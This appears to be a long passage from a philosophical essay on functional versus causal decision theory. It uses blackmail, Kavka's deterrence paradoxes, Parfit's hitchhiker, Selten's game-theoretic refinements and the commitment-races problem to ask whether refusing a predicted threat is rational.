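Topper hoped that experiments like these would settle what philosophical argument had not. But his simulations copy agents according to their total score over every round, which is the measure that FDT's defenders already favour. In rounds where both boxes are full, CDT agents earn 11,000 and FDT agents earn 10,000, so CDT would spread if only those rounds counted towards reproduction. Schwarz had already accepted that FDT agents do better on average across a population, and Topper's simulations don't include the unselfish CDT agents that Schwarz would build.

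None of the three games involves a threat. The game with transparent boxes comes closest, since an FDT agent gives up a guaranteed gain after seeing what the predictor did. But she still collects the smaller prize when the predictor wrongly expects her to take both boxes, whereas a blackmailer's mistake ruins her.

Applying Topper's method to the two million people would give roughly these results over 100 rounds: each payer would lose $100,000, about 99% of refusers would lose nothing, and nearly all the other refusers would lose $1,000,000. Refusers would spread for the same reason that their average loss is $100 rather than $1,000.

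## If refusing is the best policy, is refusing the rational act?

Carl can accept that people who refuse lose less on average. He can also agree that he should become such a person, if he can manage it before the blackmailer makes her prediction. He still pays once the letter has come. To change his mind, Fiona needs an argument like this one:

1. If false alarms are rare enough, it is rational to adopt a policy of refusing.
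2. If it is rational to adopt a policy, it is rational to carry it out when the occasion arises.
3. It is therefore rational to refuse when a letter arrives.

Carl accepts the first step but disputes the second, the carry-through premise. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a version of it, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. The word "predictably" makes this sound safer than it is, because it describes a standing disposition, which Carl already agrees is worth having. When a refuser receives a letter, the blackmailer has failed to predict the refusal.

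The premise also needs a restriction. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill mentions a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Adopting CDT would be rational there, and the unrestricted premise would make it rational to pay blackmailers. A defender of FDT therefore has to limit the premise to policies that are beneficial because someone predicts the acts they prescribe. The restricted premise still covers Mechanical Blackmail.

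### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

During the Cold War, philosophers argued over the same premise as it applied to nuclear retaliation. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because spies or a leak might expose the bluff. Yet if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

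Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
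4. If the offence happened, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

He adds the moral assumption that one should maximize expected utility when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake and the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. The agent should therefore intend to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. This is his first paradox, and it contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong.

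Kavka explains the conflict by noting that an intention completes the act of forming it and begins the act of carrying it out. People usually form an intention because they want to do the thing intended, so judging it by either act gives the same result. But an agent forms a deterrent intention hoping never to act on it. Its good effects come from other people's reactions, and she gets them only if the occasion for retaliating never arises.

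His second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. She knows she would have conclusive reasons not to, so pledging to retaliate won't make her intend it. Even if she could produce the disposition through willpower, it would conflict with her own view of what she had reason to do. The third paradox is that she may therefore have a duty to corrupt herself by starting a process that will turn her into someone who would retaliate.

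Kavka writes about morality, and the victims of the retaliation he considers are mostly other people, whereas Fiona's refusal ruins her and her blackmailer. But he notes that the same structure appears when only self-interest is involved. For example, a small country may deter invasion by being disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. The blackmailer's skill at prediction stops Fiona from bluffing, as leaks and spies do in Kavka's example.

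### Gauthier's condition

David Gauthier denied the first paradox. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is rational to act on it should deterrence fail. When the agent adopted the policy, she accepted the risk that deterrence would fail and she would have to retaliate. Dworkin (1985) takes a similar position about permissibility in *Nuclear Intentions*, holding that someone whose threat is legitimate needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

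Gauthier's claim applies only if failure is unlikely enough for the intention to be worth forming. One can write this condition by giving the nation's best outcome, no attack, a value of 1, and its worst, an attack followed by retaliation, a value of 0. Suffering an attack without retaliating falls in between, at *u*. If *p* is the probability of attack when the nation would not retaliate, and *q* the probability when it would, then it should intend to retaliate if

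$$1-q > (1-p) + p\,u, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q < p\,(1-u)$$

To apply this to blackmail, replace the attack with a letter and retaliation with refusal. The probability of a letter is 1 − *b* for a payer and *a* for a refuser. If getting no letter is worth 1 and ruin is worth 0, then paying is worth 1 − *c*/*D*. Substituting these gives

$$a < (1-b)\,\frac{c}{D}$$

which is exactly Fiona's threshold for refusing.

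The inequalities match, but the numbers can be very different. The condition requires the policy to cut the probability of attack by a proportion greater than *u*. If a nation that suffered an attack without retaliating would keep only a tenth of what it values, its policy has to make an attack more than 10% less likely. In Mechanical Blackmail, someone who pays keeps nearly everything, so *u* is 0.999 and a policy of refusing has to prevent more than 99.9% of letters.

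Gauthier's probabilities also describe what an intention causes. The nation forms the intention first, and the enemy learns of it and is deterred. Carl would form it too, for the same reasons. Fiona refuses even if she had formed no intention about blackmail before the letter came, so Gauthier's argument is not enough to justify her refusal.

### Parfit and Lewis reply

Parfit rejected this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an example that closely resembles Schwarz's demand for $1. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and he uses it to make the other work for him. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores all threats and believes it rational to do so. His tormentor can see this, so the change is almost certain to end his slavery. But one day the tormentor forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both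 up unless the victim gives him a coconut. The victim refuses, and they both die.

Parfit thinks the victim was right to change himself. He is even willing to say that the victim isn't irrational, since it was rational to acquire the belief he acts on. But he says the act itself is irrational, because the victim knows it will be disastrous for him and better for nobody.

Parfit argues that a belief doesn't become true because one had good reason to make oneself believe it. That is surely right, and it refutes anyone who concludes that ignoring threats is rational because it is useful to believe so. Fiona can avoid this objection by arguing from the usefulness of refusing instead. Parfit's case against her then rests on his verdict about the coconut, which she finds as unconvincing as Schwarz's verdict about the dollar.

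Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, describes two ways to escape the paradox. One can say, with the philosopher Anthony Kenny, that it was wrong to form the intention, or, with Gauthier, that it is right to fulfil it. Dworkin says that Lewis and Kavka took neither way, and treated whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as logically independent questions. Carl's position on blackmail is like theirs. Few people take Kenny's position on blackmail, because binding oneself to refuse wrongs nobody and plainly saves money.

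Gauthier (1994) later changed his position, and says in *Assure and Threaten* that his new argument sometimes departs significantly from the 1984 paper. He still held that it can be rational to keep an assurance after receiving the benefit, but no longer that it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed. His new test compares how the agent will do by carrying out her plan with how she would have done if she had never adopted it. Someone who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if she had never made it.

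### Parfit's hitchhiker

The new test fits what many people think about Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller whom a driver rescues from the desert only if he foresees that she will pay him in town. Yudkowsky and Soares use a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, a fee of $1,000 and a death as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travellers, their average losses are

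$$\text{Would pay: } 0.99\times\$1{,}000 + 0.01\times\$1{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}990$$

$$\text{Would not pay: } 0.99\times\$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000$$

Carl and Eve would keep the money once they reached town, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. Fiona pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that her choice has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They suggest that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and that this may be because they picture someone dying in the desert or feel that a traveller who doesn't pay is betraying the person who saved her life.

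The hitchhiker is the most persuasive example of the carry-through premise, but it differs from blackmail in several ways.

| | Traveller who pays in town | Victim who refuses with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of carrying out the policy now | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Her total loss | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Usual loss under the opposite policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Was the prediction about her correct? | Yes | No |
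| Accuracy at which the policy becomes worthwhile | About 50.03% | About 99.9% |

The traveller who pays has already received the benefit her policy was meant to secure, but the refuser who gets a letter is one of the few for whom the policy failed, and she never benefits from it. Someone who uses Gauthier's 1994 test can therefore feel bound to pay the driver and still consistently pay the blackmailer. By the same test, she would take Right in Bomb, where she would otherwise burn.

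But someone can also pass this test by doing something few people would accept. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines that everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only people predicted to cut off a leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. Someone who wakes and later cuts off her leg is better off than if she had slept forever, so she passes the test, as the traveller does. Bentham's Bulldog thinks cutting off the leg would be crazy because she is already awake.

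If people would pay the driver but keep the leg, they can't be paying because of the structure the two cases share. More likely, they think the traveller owes the driver something. That is a good reason to pay him, but the victim of blackmail owes no one anything, so the intuition gives her little reason to refuse.

### Precommitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for the premise without relying on the hitchhiker. They find it odd that Carl and Eve would pay someone to make them refuse, yet won't simply refuse. Precommitting takes foresight and sometimes money, and Fiona gets the same result without either by doing what she would have committed herself to do.

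They add that a correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. Carl would want to stop following CDT before his next encounter with a predictor. Fiona does not want to follow CDT just this once, even with the letter in her hand, because she expects that if FDT advised people in her position to pay, blackmailers would threaten them more often. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way.

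Self-endorsement is a weak test, though, because Fiona assesses switching by the same method that leads her to refuse. A follower of a rule like "always obey this rule" would pass too. The test counts against CDT, since Carl's theory fails by its own standard, but it can't show that Fiona's standard is right.

The argument from the value of information starts from the common economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Eve violates this principle in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If she wears a blindfold, and the predictor foresees what she will do while wearing it, she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see the boxes, she takes both and expects only $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

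Blackmail gives a smaller example. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.0009 and Eve can have her mail burned unread. If she reads the blackmailer's letter, she expects to pay $1,000. If she burns it, she can't pay, so her expected loss is $900, assuming the blackmailer was equally good at predicting that she would burn it. Eve would therefore pay up to $100 to avoid reading her mail. Fiona would pay nothing to avoid it, because she wouldn't pay the blackmailer whether or not she read the letter.

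This argument counts more against Eve than against Carl. Carl would also have his post burned if he could arrange it before the prediction, but he would then be paying to influence the blackmailer. Kavka credits the economist Thomas Schelling, among others, with the observation that someone trying to deter another person may gain by lacking information, having fewer options or being irrational. The principle about information is most plausible when nobody else reacts to what the agent will know. After the prediction, when the blackmailer can no longer react, Carl wants to read the letter, while Eve would still burn it.

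Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments are persuasive because of a third, that refusers achieve more utility. The case for the premise therefore depends on the population averages that Carl has already accepted without changing his mind.

### A right disposition and a wrong act

MacAskill accepts the averages but rejects the premise. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that we can evaluate characters, motives, rules and ways of deciding, among other things, as well as acts. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right option in each category is the one with the highest expected utility. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility causally. It implies that, in the blackmail problem, the right sort of person to be is one who refuses, but the right act once the letter arrives is to pay.

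MacAskill compares this with chess. A player wins by checkmate, but one who thinks only about checkmate will lose to someone who follows good rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, an agent who follows the best available procedure may do something that is wrong by the correct standard. MacAskill rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, the act is irrational, but the disposition that produces it is rational.

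MacAskill thinks FDT's proponents conflate the best policy with the rational act. When they defend FDT by how well its followers do over a lifetime, they seem to be looking for the best procedure and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. He compares this to rule-consequentialism, the moral theory that an act is right if it conforms to the best set of rules, even if breaking them would do more good in that case.

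Global CDT also has to specify when a disposition is judged. Before the prediction, being a refuser causes the blackmailer to leave Carl alone. After the letter arrives, being a refuser causes his ruin, so the best disposition is then to pay, and it agrees with the right act unless he expects more blackmailers. The conflict that MacAskill describes is therefore partly between judgments made at different times, and Fiona can ask why she should follow the later one. MacAskill can answer that the later time is when she acts.

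Bentham's Bulldog argues that decision theories are about which decisions are wise when one makes them, not about the best disposition to have or the best way to program an AI. On this view, refusing may be the better disposition against a reliable predictor, but once the threat has come, it is rational to pay $100 to avoid ruin. Pointing out that refusers do better assumes that asking which disposition is best is the same as asking which decision is rational, so anyone who believes this needs another argument.

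The last point is fair. But defining decision theory as the study of acts doesn't refute Fiona, because the carry-through premise is also about acts. Under that premise, an act is rational if it belongs to the right policy. Bentham's Bulldog needs a reason to judge the act by its effects alone, and the only one available is the reason behind Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that she already knows how each option will turn out.

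Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the opposite view by asking which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would learn the correct theory and do worse. But a parent who is glad that her daughter is disposed to refuse could still tell her to pay if the daughter phoned after receiving a blackmail letter. If the daughter would take that advice, a good enough predictor would foresee the call and send the letter.

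### FDT as a theory of commitment

Commitment theory, proposed in July 2026, aims to settle the dispute by reclassifying FDT. It starts from the fact that everyone agrees one should precommit to refusing if one can. It then recommends making one general commitment as soon as possible, which is always to do what it would have been good to have precommitted to. Anyone who makes this commitment will refuse blackmailers, pay the driver in town and take the box with the bomb, as a follower of FDT would.

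The proposal concedes to Schwarz, MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog that the act of refusing is irrational. Decision theory deals with which choices are rational, and commitment theory with how to make one's future self choose irrationally when doing so is beneficial. A person who refuses with the letter in her hand needn't think that she is affecting the past or that she might be a simulation. She is keeping a commitment her earlier self made, and was unlucky to receive the letter. FDT's defenders keep all their recommendations and their view that an ideal agent would follow them, but they give up the claim that the act of refusing is rational, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider essential.

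The proposal also makes it easier to imagine a real person refusing. People already bind themselves in small ways, such as resolving to get up early and then doing it when they would rather stay in bed. Kavka doubted that a pledge could work when the agent knows she will have conclusive reasons to break it, and he thought that the resulting disposition would in any case not be a rational intention. A follower of commitment theory can accept that the disposition is not a rational intention. The proposal leaves open the psychological question of whether a person would keep the pledge when doing so costs $1,000,000.

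The proposal is less helpful to someone who opens the letter having never made the general commitment. She can make it now, but by Carl's reasoning it won't help against this blackmailer, who made the prediction yesterday. Fiona says the recipient should still refuse. The commitment is also less clearly beneficial than it sounds, because the best precommitment would have depended on which predictors one was likely to meet, as Newcomb's Revenge shows. Even the proposal's inventor regards it as a more palatable way to present these ideas and thinks the original view is closer to the truth.

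Older theories differ on whether refusing is rational for someone who never committed to it. In the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent who has adopted a plan can rationally carry it out even when she would now do better by abandoning it. This supports refusing only if she had planned to refuse. Under Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, she should choose the act that the best disposition would produce, whether or not she ever adopted that disposition. Schwarz groups Fisher's theory with FDT and Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory, under which an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do.

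### How Carl could protect himself

Carl can be safe from blackmailers without accepting the carry-through premise, as long as he acts early. Kavka lists three kinds of agent to whom a defender can hand over the job of retaliating, namely people known to be eager for revenge, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, suitably altered. Carl could similarly put his money under the control of a brother who hates blackmailers, install software that blocks the payment, or change himself.

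The first two are binding commitments. Schwarz is sympathetic to the view, which he attributes to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. This ability would help with some puzzles about infinity as well as with threats. But most people find it hard to bind themselves. The brother must ignore any pleading, and the software must have no emergency override, because a good predictor would foresee that Carl would use one.

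A lock also blocks payments that Carl ought to make. Suppose some blackmailers threaten him whether or not he would pay, while the rest threaten him only if he would. If the first group makes up a proportion *k* of all the blackmailers he might meet, a permanent lock costs *k* × $1,000,000 on average, and having no lock costs $1,000. The lock is therefore worth having only if *k* is below 0.1%. He might do better with a lock that could distinguish the two groups, but someone would have to specify how to distinguish them.

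Self-modification is more flexible. If Carl could change how he makes decisions, he would make himself refuse blackmailers whose predictions the change can influence and keep paying the others. As in Retro Blackmail, this would not protect him from anyone who already has a copy of his old self.

This gap is permanent, because Carl has no causal reason to make his new self refuse someone whose prediction he can no longer influence. It would matter a great deal for a computer program whose old versions are still in circulation, but it may hardly matter for people, since nobody is likely to have a detailed enough record of how a person used to think.

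Carl could also acquire the pride that Schwarz imagines for Donald, and refusing would then be rational under CDT. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have made creatures resist threats by giving them this kind of pride, without making them follow anything like FDT.

The next table shows what each kind of agent does when it receives a letter, if false alarms are otherwise rare. Fiona has followed FDT all along.

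| Agent | Blackmailer simulates him or her after the change | Blackmailer uses an older copy | Blackmailer goes by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl with a permanent lock | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Carl, self-modified | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Carl, made proud | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fiona | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the last column, refusing loses $1,000,000 and prevents nothing. A proud Carl also ignores the false-alarm rate. If the blackmailer threatened 1% of refusers, Carl would lose $10,000 on average by refusing, while Fiona would pay the $1,000. He wouldn't regret the difference, because he would value revenge more than the money. But he should count it as a cost when deciding whether to become proud.

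The policy also has a moral drawback. Carl's desire for revenge has to be sincere to deter blackmailers reliably, and it may show itself when there is nobody to deter. Kavka would call this self-corruption, since Carl sets out to become someone who gives some considerations far too much weight. Kavka also describes a paradox in which a partly corrupt agent would do wrong by reforming himself. If Carl came to dislike his vengefulness and cured it, he would lose his deterrent, because the next blackmailer would notice the change.

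Carl will refuse to pay if defying the blackmailer is worth more to him than *D* − *c*, the damage minus the payment. If she demands $99,000 and threatens a loss of $100,000, defying her has to be worth more than $1,000 to him, which is easy to believe of an ordinary person. If she demands $1 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000, it has to be worth more than $999,999. To pay the driver who rescued him from the desert, he only has to value keeping his word at more than $1,000.

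## What if the blackmailer chooses a policy too?

So far the blackmailer has followed a fixed rule of threatening the people she predicts will pay. She wants the $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 if her program published the information. If she instead picks whichever rule serves those interests best, Mechanical Blackmail becomes a game between two players.

People were analysing blackmail in this way long before anyone proposed FDT. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, describes a game where the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. One of Ellsberg's remedies is for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably. The blackmailer's program binds her in this way, which leaves a game with only two steps.

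### Threat and response

```
Blackmailer
 ├─ leaves the victim alone:  victim $0,           blackmailer $0
 └─ threatens
     Victim
      ├─ pays:                victim −$1,000,      blackmailer +$1,000
      └─ refuses:             victim −$1,000,000,  blackmailer −$1,000,000
```

Suppose for now that the blackmailer can't predict the victim at all. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player would do better by changing only her own. "Threaten, pay" is one equilibrium. "Never threaten, always refuse" is another, because threatening a victim who refuses would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000, and the victim loses nothing by being willing to refuse if nobody threatens her.

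In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which game theorists call subgame perfection. The strategies must also be in equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including parts the players never reach. One such part begins when a threat arrives. The victim then does better by paying, so "never threaten, always refuse" fails. Only "threaten, pay" passes, and this is how Carl would play.

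In 1975 Selten added a test of whether players' strategies would still be best if players occasionally made moves they didn't intend, as these mistakes became vanishingly rare. If the blackmailer threatens by mistake with probability *ε*, a victim who would pay loses *ε* × $1,000 on average, and one who would refuse loses *ε* × $1,000,000. Paying is better however small *ε* is, so "never threaten, always refuse" also fails this test.

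This looks bad for Fiona, whose blackmailer also makes rare mistakes. But Selten's slips are equally likely whatever the victim would do, so being willing to pay protects against them without attracting more threats. It does attract threats if the blackmailer can read the victim's policy before deciding whether to make one, because she then threatens the people who would pay.

| | Average cost of a policy of paying | Average cost of a policy of refusing |
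|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer can't read the policy and intends no threats | *ε* × $1,000 | *ε* × $1,000,000 |
| Blackmailer reads the policy and responds to it | (1 − *ε*) × $1,000 | *ε* × $1,000,000 |

In the lower row, refusing is better if *ε* is below about 0.0999%. Selten's tests now favour refusing, provided that the victim moves only once, by choosing a policy before the blackmailer acts. Carl will say that the victim moves again when the letter arrives. If the tree includes this later move, subgame perfection requires her to pay, regardless of the policy she chose earlier, and a blackmailer who foresees this will threaten her. So Carl and Fiona can't use game theory to settle their disagreement until they agree on how to draw the tree.

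### The blackmailer's own threshold

With $1,000 to gain and $1,000,000 to lose, the blackmailer should threaten a particular victim only if she is more than about 99.9% sure of being paid. A good predictor doesn't guarantee this much confidence, because it also depends on how many people would refuse. If *r* is the share of refusers and she recognises every payer, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{would pay} \mid \text{predicted to pay}) = \frac{1-r}{(1-r) + r\,a}$$

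The next table applies this to a million people, using Yudkowsky and Soares's false-alarm rate of 0.09%. The last column shows what she would make by threatening everyone she predicts will pay.

| Share who would refuse | Correct predictions of payment | False alarms | Share of these predictions that are correct | Her net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 90 | 99.99% | +$810 million |
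| 50% | 500,000 | 450 | 99.91% | +$50 million |
| 90% | 100,000 | 810 | 99.2% | −$710 million |
| 99.99% | 100 | 900 | 10% | −$900 million |

When nearly everyone refuses, nine in ten of the blackmailer's predictions of payment are false alarms, even though she is no worse at recognising refusers than before. A careful blackmailer would have stopped acting on these predictions much earlier, once refusers exceeded about 52.6% of the population. Refusing is then even safer than you would expect from the false-alarm rate, because she no longer sends letters in response to false alarms.

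But paying is safe there too. The few people who would pay get the same protection as everyone else and lose far less if a stray threat arrives. If each person chooses separately, some refusers therefore have a reason to switch to paying, and if enough switch, threats become profitable again. Fiona can resist this if most of the others reason as she does, because her decision procedure then also determines their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which ten people each receive $1,000,000 if all of them spend $1,000 to vote. Followers of CDT stay home unless they already expect the other nine to vote, while followers of FDT vote because they know the others will reach the same conclusion.

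### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Some blackmailers may not bother with predictions. Someone who loses nothing if the secret comes out can send the same letter to thousands of people and collect from whoever pays. Let *q* be the share of blackmailers who threaten regardless, and assume that the others never overlook a payer. A victim who would pay always gets a letter and loses *c*. A victim who would refuse gets one from every indiscriminate blackmailer, and from the others at the false-alarm rate. Refusing is the better policy if

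$$q + (1-q)\,a < \frac{c}{D}$$

With no false alarms, this gives the same 0.1% limit as for Carl's lock. At a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, Fiona refuses only if *q* is below about 0.01%, so one indiscriminate blackmailer in 10,000 is enough to make her pay.

A recipient can learn a good deal from a letter about which kind of blackmailer sent it, but only if she would refuse to pay. Suppose *q* is 0.05% and the false-alarm rate is 0.01%. Out of ten million refusers, 5,000 get letters from indiscriminate blackmailers and about 1,000 get false alarms from the others. A refuser who gets a letter should therefore be about 83% confident that her blackmailer is indiscriminate. Ten million payers all get letters, only 5,000 of them from indiscriminate blackmailers, so a payer's confidence should stay at 0.05%.

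In this example, a policy of refusing costs Fiona $600 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so she refuses, even though her blackmailer probably never cared what she would do. If she used 83% in the formula instead of 0.05%, she would pay, but then the selective blackmailers would foresee this and threaten her. Under FDT, she can't use the letter's arrival in this way, because whether it arrives depends on her policy.

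She can also use other information. For example, the police might announce that a gang has sent an identical letter to every house in her town. A letter with this announcement is a different input to her decision procedure, so she can respond to it differently. If such announcements accompany all the indiscriminate letters and no others, she should pay when she hears an announcement and refuse otherwise. This policy costs about $100 on average, compared with $600 for always refusing.

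The announcement has to be hard to fake, though. If a selective blackmailer could imitate it, she would predict that Fiona pays anyone with an announcement, and would attach one to every letter. Fiona would then lose $1,000 almost every time.

### Bomb as ransomware

In July 2026, the designer of pragmatic FDT used a game of this kind to defend choosing Left in Bomb. The defence compares the predictor to an extortionist who uses ransomware, software that encrypts a company's files until the company pays. Encrypting the files is like planting the bomb, paying $100 is like taking Right, and refusing to pay is like taking Left. The comparison adds only that the extortionist also suffers if the company refuses, through wasted effort, bad publicity and police attention. This gives the extortionist a reason to predict how companies will respond and leave alone any that would refuse.

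The comparison depends on distinguishing two ways of predicting. In Newcomb's original problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do and changes nothing she can see. In Bomb and blackmail, the predictor forecasts what she would do in a situation that may never arise, and uses the forecast to decide whether it arises. The designer argues that one can always redescribe such a predictor as another player with its own goals. On this view, an agent who refuses and meets the one real bomb in a trillion trillion cases bears "the price of a policy", and players in games often accept a loss in one case for gains in the others.

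The extra cost makes refusing easier to understand, because the company has an opponent it can deter. But the appeal to games has the same weakness as Demski's comparison with a gambler, who takes the risk before knowing the result. A game theorist applying Selten's tests would advise the company to pay once it had lost its files.

The designer concedes much of this, arguing that critics of FDT judge the case where things go wrong, while its defenders judge the whole policy, and that the meaning of "rational" doesn't determine which of them is correct. Game theorists have long had the same dispute over whether to honour a commitment after it has stopped being worthwhile. This description seems fair, but it doesn't help someone who has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

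### The race to commit

An indiscriminate blackmailer may also be acting strategically. *The Blackmail Equation* describes Baron Chastity, who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she gives him money. Revealing it would be devastating for him too, but this makes no difference if he can credibly commit to the threat, because the countess will pay and he will never have to carry it out. For the same reason, he could even promise to burn down his own palace if she refuses.

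Suppose the blackmailer commits herself in this way to threatening everyone, including refusers, and Fiona finds out before she settles on a policy. The letter now comes in both of Fiona's hypotheticals, because the blackmailer ignores her policy. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so Fiona pays.

But the commitment is only profitable if the blackmailer can be more than 99.9% sure that it will make people pay. If Fiona were known to refuse even blackmailers who had committed themselves, a sensible blackmailer wouldn't commit herself against Fiona. So each would like to settle her policy first and have the other adapt to it.

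| | Victim pays only blackmailers who have committed themselves | Victim refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer commits to threatening everyone | Victim −$1,000, blackmailer +$1,000 | −$1,000,000 each |
| Blackmailer threatens only those she expects to pay her | $0 each | $0 each |

These payoffs are the same as in the original game. There are again two equilibria, one where the blackmailer wins and one where the victim does, and the victim who refuses everyone still relies on a response that would ruin her if the blackmailer tested it. Letting both players choose policies therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs in their choice of policies.

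*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the competition that results between agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody created their options through malice. Such agents are bullies who make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, but they are also cowards who give in to credible threats. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away her steering wheel.

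Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if she commits before learning about the other's commitments, even if the other made them years ago, because those commitments then can't sway her. This rewards agents for committing early, while they still know little, and two agents who do so in ignorance of each other may both lose the ability to back down. In his example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into a war when they meet.

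Parfit's island story contains a hint of the same problem. Parfit notes that the tormentor foolishly failed to threaten to disregard any change in his victim's disposition. If the tormentor had already committed himself to disregarding such changes, the victim's decision to ignore threats would have killed them both at once.

### Telling threats from bargaining

Anyone who resolves to resist threats has to know what counts as a threat. Like a blackmailer, a shopkeeper who keeps the bread unless you pay makes what you get depend on what you do, and a person who refused all such demands couldn't buy food.

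Parfit calls a conditional announcement a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the person who hears it. By this test, the letter in Mechanical Blackmail is a threat. If the blackmailer had nothing to lose from exposure, the letter would only be a warning, even though her victim would be in the same trouble.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* instead compares each outcome with a default where the other person makes no demand. In extortion, the victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter but leaves the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than the default. Mechanical Blackmail meets these conditions, since the default is that no letter comes. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a supplier says she will stop deliveries unless her customer pays more. This looks like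 extortion if the default is that deliveries continue, and like an offer if the default is no contract.

Another proposal avoids the default by asking whether the target would be better off if others knew that she would refuse. Someone facing the Mechanical Blackmailer would be better off, so the demand is extortion. Parfit's hitchhiker would die in the desert if he were known to refuse, so the driver's demand is a trade. The test matches Fiona's choices in both cases, but it fails against a blackmailer who has committed to threatening everyone. Being known to refuse would then cost the victim $1,000,000, so the test classes the demand as a trade. It gives the right answer only if it is applied to the situation before the blackmailer committed, which brings back the question of who came first.

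### Does FDT have an answer?

Some defenders of FDT think that a sensible agent can avoid the race by sometimes giving in. They illustrate this with the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division of $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. Suppose you think $5 each is fair and the proposer insists on keeping $6. If you accept slightly less than five times in six, the proposer makes slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by being greedy. You still reach a deal most of the time, and you don't have to commit before the proposer does.

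The same idea would greatly soften Fiona's policy. A blackmailer who stands to lose $1,000,000 makes no profit from a victim who refuses one threat in 1,001 at random, if the blackmailer can't foresee which one. If the victim refuses slightly more often than that, a self-interested blackmailer who knows it will leave her alone. If a threat comes anyway, she loses only about $2,000 on average, whereas a strict refuser would lose $1,000,000. By the prior averages, this policy beats paying if fewer than about half of the people who adopt it get threats.

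Occasional refusal works so well only because exposure is a disaster for the blackmailer. If exposure cost her just $1,000, the victim would have to refuse more than half the time, at an average cost of over $500,000 per threat. If it cost her nothing, she could expect to profit unless the victim always refused.

Critics also object that the proposal assumes the blackmailer will adapt to the victim. A blackmailer can use the same reasoning to commit to punishing people who randomise, expecting them to adapt to her. Which of them should give way then depends on what each initially believed about the other, and those beliefs may not be compatible.

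In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the claim that the method might stop a small conflict between commitments from growing into a disaster. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

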